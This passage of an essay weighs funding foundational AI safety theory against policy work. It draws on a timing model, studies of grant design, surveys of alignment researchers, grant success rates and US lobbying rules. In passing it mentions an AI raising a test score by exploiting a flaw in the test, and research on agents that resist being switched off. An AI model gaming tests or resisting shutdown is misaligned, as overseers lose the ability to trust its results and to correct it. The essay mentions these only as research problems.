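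The model also treats policy and theory as competing, although policy can give theory more time. If a campaign has a 5% chance of turning the fast case into the slow one, it raises the chance that a theory that takes eight years to develop is ready in time from 15% to about 18%, which increases the value of all such research by more than a fifth. Theory can also be useful in stages, for example if half-finished work helps later AI systems to complete it. A donor who expects that should use a much shorter time than eight years.

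### Whether AI can shorten theoretical work

The case for funding more theory in 2026 depends heavily on this question. In its July announcement, Resolution claimed that the most capable AI systems could finally make "nontrivial theoretical progress". It also argued that theoretical research has more sources of "ground truth" than "empirical metric climbing", or work that tries to raise a test score. An AI system can raise a test score without making anything safer, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test, whereas a proof with a gap is wrong however convincing it looks.

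Mathematics suits automation for this reason. A system can try a thousand proofs and keep the one that a proof checker such as Lean accepts. A single counterexample can also refute a conjecture, and people can check it without knowing how the system found it.

Resolution's founders are well placed to judge what AI can do for theory, but they also have a stake in the claim, because part of their grant will pay for AI systems to do this reasoning. The announcement doesn't mention any theorem about AI safety that an AI system has proved, and it describes success with semi-automated theory as something Resolution still has to demonstrate.

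Even very good automated provers would speed up only part of the work. A proof checker can't establish whether a formal definition of honesty captures what people mean by honesty. Suppose that four of the eight years go into proving theorems and four into deciding which definitions and assumptions are right. If AI speeds up the proofs tenfold but not the rest, the project takes 4.4 years. A hundredfold speedup would save only about four more months.

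Most of philosophy is hard to check. Suppose one AI system argues that a chatbot's reports of suffering are evidence of suffering, and another argues that they are not. Wei Dai points out that nobody has a reliable way to tell which is right. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it will soon do philosophy well.

AI could speed up parts of some philosophical work. Elliott Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem, for example, includes claims about what an agent with certain preferences would choose. An AI system could search for a case in which the agent resists being switched off, and a philosopher could then verify it. AI could also find inconsistencies among principles that people accept, though deciding which principle to give up would still take human judgement.

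Theory may now produce results much sooner, while philosophy takes as long as before, which favours funding theory if time is short. But if AI systems take over much of the proving, human researchers will be needed mostly for questions whose answers can't be checked automatically, so a grant to someone good at choosing definitions could be worth more than before.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

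The case for funding neglected research depends on money being able to get researchers to do it. For foundational AI safety, that often means persuading a mathematician or philosopher to change subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change subject, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

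The NIH sometimes issues calls for applications that set aside money for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Myers studied calls of this kind with budgets of roughly $2–3 million. He measured how similar each call's text was to a scientist's earlier publications and recorded whether the scientist applied. Because the calls varied in both similarity and funding, he could estimate how much extra money would make up for a less familiar subject. He also accounted for the possibility that scientists may avoid a call if they expect many competitors.

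Scientists required a fourfold increase in expected funding to make up for moving one standard deviation away from their earlier work. Myers illustrates the size of such a move with virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one, about one standard deviation further from their earlier work than the dengue project.

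In an early version of the study, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the fourfold increase came to an extra $1 million a year. Myers also estimated that scientists would expect about $4 million in return for changing their research by 30%, a common change in the data. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call affected the decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

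Myers also tested whether winning a grant changed what scientists did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Targeted calls could still be good value. In the early version of the study, directed and undirected research looked about the same in costs and benefits. According to the published version, the scientists who apply to targeted calls are more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

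Getting theorists to switch subjects could cost far less, because a mathematician doesn't need to buy new equipment, and a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. The San Francisco fellowship got philosophers to switch for $60,000 each. But those who applied were probably among the most willing, and the next hundred might cost much more each.

Some of the obstacles to changing fields that Myers describes don't involve equipment and apply to mathematicians as well as scientists, such as specialised knowledge, preferences about what to study, and colleagues in their old field. The fading effect could therefore be a problem for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, since a mathematician who spends two years on alignment may go back to number theory when the grant ends. This matters less to a donor who expects transformative AI within those two years.

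### Long, flexible grants

The argument from sequential thought also assumes that researchers will use several years of freedom to attempt something difficult. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, revised 2011) tested that assumption by comparing two ways of funding biologists.

The paper opens with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who applied for an NIH grant in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of his effort on it anyway. Four years later the NIH renewed the grant enthusiastically, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. If the project had failed, his NIH funding would have ended.

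The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, tries to encourage risky research. It chooses people instead of projects, appoints them for about five years and usually renews them at least once. If it drops scientists, it funds them for two more years. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project with defined deliverables. The institute was more lenient at the first review, as it had promised. It dropped 15.5% of investigators at that review and 28% at the second, when success mattered much more.

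Azoulay and colleagues compared 69 Hughes investigators appointed in 1993–1995 with 348 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH funding. They gave more weight to prize winners who had resembled the investigators before the appointments in traits such as field, age and number of highly cited papers. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

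Hughes funding appeared to raise the number of papers by 39% and almost double the number among the most-cited 1%. The investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier paper. This rise in failures would be harder to explain if the institute had only picked scientists who were about to succeed anyway. The investigators also changed research topics more than the comparison group did.

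Selection could still explain part of the result, because the institute may be good at recognising scientists who are about to try something new. The investigators also had larger research budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The study therefore can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money.

For AI safety, the timing of the effect matters as much as its size. The two groups performed about equally for the first three years, and the investigators did better only four to five years after their appointment. In the timing model's fast case, work that takes five years has a 33% chance of being finished in time.

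In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) found much smaller effects when they separated a grant's length from the rest of the package. They surveyed professors at the 150 US universities that receive the most research funding and offered each an imaginary grant of random size and duration. The professors then said how the grant would change their work, for example whether they would take more risks or work faster.

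Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Changing a grant's design by a realistic 15–30% shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters more by influencing who applies than by changing what the winners do.

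The two studies' results are compatible. Hughes funding differs from an NIH grant by much more than 30% in length, and it comes with freedom, detailed feedback and a good chance of renewal. The Hughes investigators also had tenure or were on track for it. But people's answers about an imaginary grant may differ from what they would do with a real one.

Most independent theorists are more like the untenured professors, so a three-year grant might not make them much bolder than a one-year grant would. But the professors in the survey already had salaries. A theorist without one may have to stop when the grant ends, so a longer grant could determine whether the research happens at all. Long grants are also rare in American science. Myers and Tham examined about 222,000 university grants from 2000 to 2012, and fewer than 1.5% were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million, which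 is roughly the kind of grant one mathematician would need for an eight-year project.

### Patents from basic and applied grants

Donors who prefer applied research often assume that it is more likely to be useful. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, tested this by linking 365,380 NIH grants from 1980–2007 to patents. About 8% of the grants led directly to a patent, while 31% produced a paper that a company's patent later cited, so counting only direct patents would miss most of the practical use.

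Li and colleagues tried several definitions of basic research. In one comparison, they called a grant disease-oriented if its project summary mentioned a disease. Company patents cited research from 35% of those grants and 30% of the others. The rates were almost identical for grants that funded research on patients and grants that did not. Research that did not focus on patients also seemed to keep gaining links to patents on approved drugs after the links for research on patients had levelled off.

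This contradicts the view that basic research is a luxury, but gives little support to the claim that it is much more valuable than applied research. Comparing the two groups also doesn't show what an extra dollar for either would have achieved, since reviewers may have funded basic projects only when they were unusually promising. A patent can also cite a paper for legal reasons without owing much to it, and some research influences an invention without being cited in the patent.

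The study followed grants for up to 25 years, and their links to patents generally kept increasing as the grants aged. This timescale is a problem for AI safety because most of the benefit would come too late under the fast case of the timing model, though a donor can wait for some of it under the slow case.

The larger difficulty is that basic research in biology is mostly experimental. Someone who studies how yeast cells divide is doing basic research, but can see within weeks whether an idea was wrong. The closest equivalent in AI safety may be an experiment on a small neural network, which counts as applied research here, while a theorem about idealised agents can't be checked in this way. Companies also have a commercial reason to search the biomedical literature for something they can sell, whereas a theory of safe AI might go unused unless a law required it. The NIH grants did not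 pay for lobbying or advice on legislation, so the patent data can't help a donor choose between foundational research and policy work.

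## Choosing between foundational and policy work when seeking support

A donor choosing between foundational and policy work has to judge which would do more good. A researcher making the same choice also has to find funding that lasts long enough to produce results. Surveys show roughly how the researcher's colleagues regard foundational work, which matters because colleagues often review grant applications.

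### How other researchers rank theory

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on how promising they found various research directions (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Evaluations and interpretability ranked highest, followed by training and editing current models to make them safer. Getting AI to solve alignment ranked lower, and theoretical work, including corrigibility and provably safe designs, ranked lowest.

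Almost all the respondents came through a LessWrong post, and only about 40% had been in the field for at least two years. Newcomers may prefer evaluations because they are easier to start working on. But LessWrong's readers have probably heard more about agent foundations than most machine learning researchers, so the recruitment method doesn't obviously explain the low ranking. AE Studio's interests don't explain it either, since the company pursues neglected approaches and expected respondents to regard most of them as theory.

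The same respondents doubted that alignment research was on track, or that it covered the plausible approaches well, but someone who thinks the field needs new ideas may still doubt that theorists will supply them. About two-thirds seemed to favour pausing or slowing AI development. That is a view about what governments or companies should do, and someone who holds it may still see little use for another policy researcher.

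A later survey, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), asked about money more directly. It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Most of those invited had written important papers in one of the areas. Respondents chose the categories they knew and scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score showed how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The tractability score showed how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

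O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages and ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings. These are some of the more theoretical or philosophical ones:

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing conflicts between different values | 10 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4 |
| Theoretical foundations for evaluation | 24 | 4.07 | 3.81 | 15–16 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
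| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 7–8 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Causal incentives (what an agent has reason to influence) | 71 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 10 |

The two-year limit explains very little of the low position of agent foundations. The importance ratings had no time limit, and on importance alone decision theory would rank 51st and embedded agency 58th. The respondents who rated these areas had also chosen the category, so they were probably not hostile outsiders. However, different people rated different areas, and a few harsh raters could have lowered a whole category's scores.

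The top of the ranking is much less reliable than the middle. Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, but only three people rated its importance, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth person had given it a 3, it would have dropped to joint fourth. Decision theory had ten ratings on each question, and raising one importance score by two points would have moved it up only three places.

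Theory that serves a practical purpose did better, as it seems to have in the Alignment Project. Debate and the theory of evaluation both ranked in the top half, well ahead of the study of idealised agents.

A theorist cannot use either survey to decide whether to move into policy. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left policy out, and they dropped all five ethics areas because too few people had rated them. Their respondents were mostly machine learning researchers and computer scientists, so philosophers can infer little from the missing ethics results.

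### Researchers who stayed and researchers who left

In the 2023 discussion *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, mattmacdermott argued for staying in the field because most fears about misaligned AI involve agents that pursue the wrong goals, and existing theories of agency are not much help with them. He thought better theories might be within reach because so few people had spent much time looking. On this view, a lack of results so far is only weak evidence against the field.

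He wondered whether agent foundations should become more like an ordinary academic subject. One of his ideas was to have junior alignment researchers assist senior scholars in fields such as information theory, so that they could look for connections together. He named Daniel Murfet, who later helped to found Resolution, as the kind of academic the scheme might suit. Murfet's move into alignment fits the idea well, but he is only one example, and he made the move without the scheme.

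Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another participant, thought that ideas persuade academics more than money does, and that a good problem for them has to be tractable, interesting and suited to the methods they already have. He also remarked that many people conclude, "perhaps rightly so!", that technical alignment is too hard and governance is the answer. MIRI's leaders changed direction around that time for much the same reason.

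Someone who agrees with MIRI about the need for a halt does not have to move into policy. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) objected that a pause is useful only if people do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not host research on the problems it wanted solved. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more directions later. The objection seems right but incomplete. If governments agreed to a pause, the world would suddenly need people who had kept working on the theory. Someone has to pay those people until then, and Abram Demski's search for funding after he left MIRI shows how hard finding that money can be.

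Geoffrey Irving's time at the UK AI Security Institute shows that one job can combine technical and policy work, though few people have the record to move between the two so easily. In *Reflections on AISI*, he estimated that his technical advice there was at first about 80% narrow work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and by the end about 20% narrow work on alignment and 80% broad advice across the institute. He counted meetings with civil servants, lawyers and policy specialists among his favourite experiences. He then left to help found Resolution, while continuing to advise the institute.

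### What each path offers

The best-known policy fellowships differ a lot. GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) employs people to research AI governance. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in US government offices and think tanks. RAND is a large American research institute that advises governments. The table compares typical terms. The grant figures are as of 1 November 2026, and fellowship terms vary by programme and year.

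| | Independent theorist | Academic philosopher | Policy fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Mostly $10,000 to $200,000 | Similar grants, or pay for time away from teaching | Stipend or salary set by the programme |
| Duration | Often a few months to a year | Often a term to a year | Usually a few months to two years |
| Decision time | Days to several months | The same, plus the university's approval | Usually months, with fixed deadlines |
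| Host institution | Often unnecessary, but some funders require one | The university | The programme or the office that takes the fellow |
| Renewal | A new application | A permanent salary continues anyway | Sometimes a permanent job |

For a theorist, the number of months a grant covers is more useful to know than its size. Someone who needs $80,000 a year could live for three months on BlueDot's largest rapid grant and for two and a half years on its largest career transition grant. A mathematician leaving a university would be a natural fit for a career transition grant, but someone who has worked on agent foundations for ten years may not be. BlueDot also offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months for new projects and organisations, and takes about four weeks to decide.

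The GTR AI Safety Fund may suit someone who hasn't decided between theory and policy. It funds people rather than set projects, at any career stage and in any country, and covers technical and policy subjects. According to Manifund, its support ranges from initial research costs to building an organisation over several years. Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, so the fund should still exist when a first grant ends.

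Speculation Grants matter partly as a route to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's much larger rounds. The fund says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. An applicant who fails to interest anyone who has a budget for these grants therefore has very little chance of reaching the main evaluators.

A less obvious option is the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 programme on Manifund led by Marcus Abramovitch, an early backer of Timaeus. It mainly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. By late September it had given $140,000 to five projects. Proposals are public, which helps a theorist whose work others can follow but may put off someone with only a half-formed idea.

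Some funding is available only through an institution. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has committed $5 million to safety research, but it funds only universities, nonprofits and certain small companies in the US and UK. A philosopher with a university post can meet that condition more easily than an independent theorist. However, the fund covers mostly applied subjects, so neither is an obvious candidate.

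The philosopher's main advantage is a salary that continues after a grant ends. Policy fellows and independent theorists both face an end date, but the fellows work every day among potential employers. GovAI offered three former Research Scholars more permanent posts as Research Fellows, according to its annual report for 2025. These offers show that such a move is possible, but we can't calculate how often it happens without knowing how many scholars finished.

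### Three applications and a fellowship

Suppose a theorist had entered the first round of the Alignment Project, the first round of the Corrigibility Research Fund and the grantmaking.ai round. Their overall success rates were at most 7.5%, at most 8% and 5.7%. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one award would be:

1 − (0.925 × 0.92 × 0.943) = about 20%

The three outcomes are not independent, because the same person sends much the same proposal to each call. If a reviewer for one call finds the idea unclear, reviewers for the other two probably will too, and a famous co-author would help in all three. Suppose a third of applicants are strong and win three times as often as average, while the rest never win. A strong applicant then has a 51% chance of at least one award, and the average across all applicants falls to 17%. In the extreme case, where all three calls funded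 the same people as far as their budgets allowed, the average chance would be only 8%.

Rejections also lower an applicant's estimated chance with other funders. In the same example, an applicant who does not know which group they belong to starts with a 5.7% chance in the last call, which falls to about 3.9% after rejections from the other two. A theorist who has failed twice should probably get frank criticism of the proposal before sending it to a third funder.

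The 20% figure also counts all awards equally, although the Alignment Project's average award was far larger than those of the other two calls. Even if the results were independent, well over half of that 20% would come from cases where the theorist won only small grants, which might last a few months. The chance of winning enough to fund a year or more was about 7.5%, and the call that offered awards of that size is now closed.

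Policy applicants have little reason to expect better odds. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's, which has been around 4%. MATS is not a policy fellowship, but it competes for some of the same early-career people. If a policy fellowship accepted 5% of its applicants, one application to it would be less likely to succeed than one to the Alignment Project. Five applications to such fellowships would have about a 23% chance of at least one acceptance if the outcomes were independent, but they would be no more independent than those of the theorist's three applications.

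A theorist's own chances can differ greatly from these averages. Someone who writes clearly about technical subjects may stand out among applicants for a policy fellowship, even without lobbying experience, but be one of many similar applicants for a theory grant. Theorists would probably learn more from asking recent winners how their applications compared than from a published success rate.

### Lobbying and independence

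Much policy work is research and needs no special legal care, but charitable money comes with limits on lobbying. In the United States, lobbying broadly means telling legislators what to do about specific legislation, or urging the public to do so. For example, a letter asking senators to vote for a bill that requires inspectors to test models is lobbying, but a paper explaining how inspectors could run those tests is not.

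An ordinary American charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its activities. That test is vague, so many charities choose a fixed limit instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual spending on charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, and smaller shares after that, up to $1 million in total. A charity that spends $1 million a year could spend $175,000 of it on lobbying. It could spend no more than a quarter of that, $43,750, on urging the public to contact legislators.

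Private foundations face a much stricter rule. They pay a tax on money they spend on lobbying or earmark for it. They can still give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limits, which is another reason general support is valuable to policy groups. Neither kind of organisation may campaign for or against a political candidate.

The definition of lobbying excludes much policy work. An analysis can reach a firm conclusion about a bill without counting as lobbying if it presents the facts fairly and doesn't directly call on readers to act. A charity can also give technical advice when a legislative committee asks for it in writing. Advice to an agency about a regulation generally isn't lobbying either, because a regulation is not legislation. In Britain, charities may campaign for changes in the law that serve their charitable purpose, but they cannot support a political party.

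These limits hardly affect someone proving theorems. For someone moving into policy through a fellowship, they are a reason to ask who the employer would be, where the money comes from and whether the job includes lobbying. Funders can also be more cautious than the law requires, as the Long-Term Future Fund was with projects close to policy advocacy.

Losing independence may matter more to a theorist than the law does. A fellow in a legislator's office works on the legislator's priorities and usually can't publish an attack on a bill the legislator supports. A civil servant has similar duties to a government. In return, either may be able to improve a law's wording before it passes, which an outside researcher can rarely do. Fellows at research institutes have more freedom to choose subjects and publish, but less access to policymakers.

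Theorists who live on grants are not completely free to say what they think either. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. The fund withdrew John Wentworth's recommendation over his public statements, not his research. A tenured academic is probably the freest of the three to say unpopular things.

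### Combining the two, and going back

Some subjects need both foundational and policy skills. GovAI's researchers, for example, have studied how outsiders could check whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. That requires defining what counts as keeping them, which is partly conceptual work. A game theorist could study treaty verification, and a philosopher could study how much power a government should be allowed to give an AI system. Researchers who choose such subjects can apply to more funders without claiming to have changed fields.

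Presenting foundational work as applied is riskier. Someone who studies when a self-modifying agent will keep its goals could offer to test whether language models keep a trained preference after further training. This is a fair offer if the theorist would learn something from the test. If the test is included only to please reviewers, it may take up most of the year, and the funder will judge the project by the test rather than the theory. Applicants can check this by asking whether the experiment would still be worth doing if the theorem turned out to be false.

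In the discussion of agent foundations, Nora Ammann wanted close links with applied work, partly because she had seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency that had little to do with AI risk. Gietelink Oldenziel complained about the opposite problem, researchers who call whatever they already wanted to do "alignment". Reviewers have reason to be suspicious of both, so a theorist will probably be more convincing if they name the applied question a result would help to answer, and admit how far away the answer is, than if they promise a product.

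Moving into policy does not necessarily reduce dependence on one funder. Coefficient Giving funded GovAI, Horizon and RAND's AI work under its old name. Theorists have a similar problem, because grants from BlueDot, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons may all draw on Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. The GTR AI Safety Fund and the Transformative AI Fund offer more variety in funding sources, although both are new and much smaller.

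Moving from policy back to theory is likely to be harder than moving from theory to policy. A mathematician can offer a policy institute technical knowledge that its staff lack. After two years there, the same person would be applying for theory funding with no recent theorems, competing with applicants who had never stopped doing theory. Changing subject is also expensive in itself, as Myers found among biomedical scientists.

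Delay is a further problem if transformative AI is close. In the timing model, postponing an eight-year theoretical project by two years cuts its chance of being in time from 15% to about 9% if AI comes fast, but only from 80% to 76% if it comes slowly. Someone who expects the fast case should therefore not count on returning to such a project after the fellowship. Someone who expects the slow case can reasonably try policy for a year or two, especially with a university post to go back to. An independent theorist has no such post and would do well to publish nearly finished results before starting, because reviewers will look at them if the theorist applies for a theory grant again.
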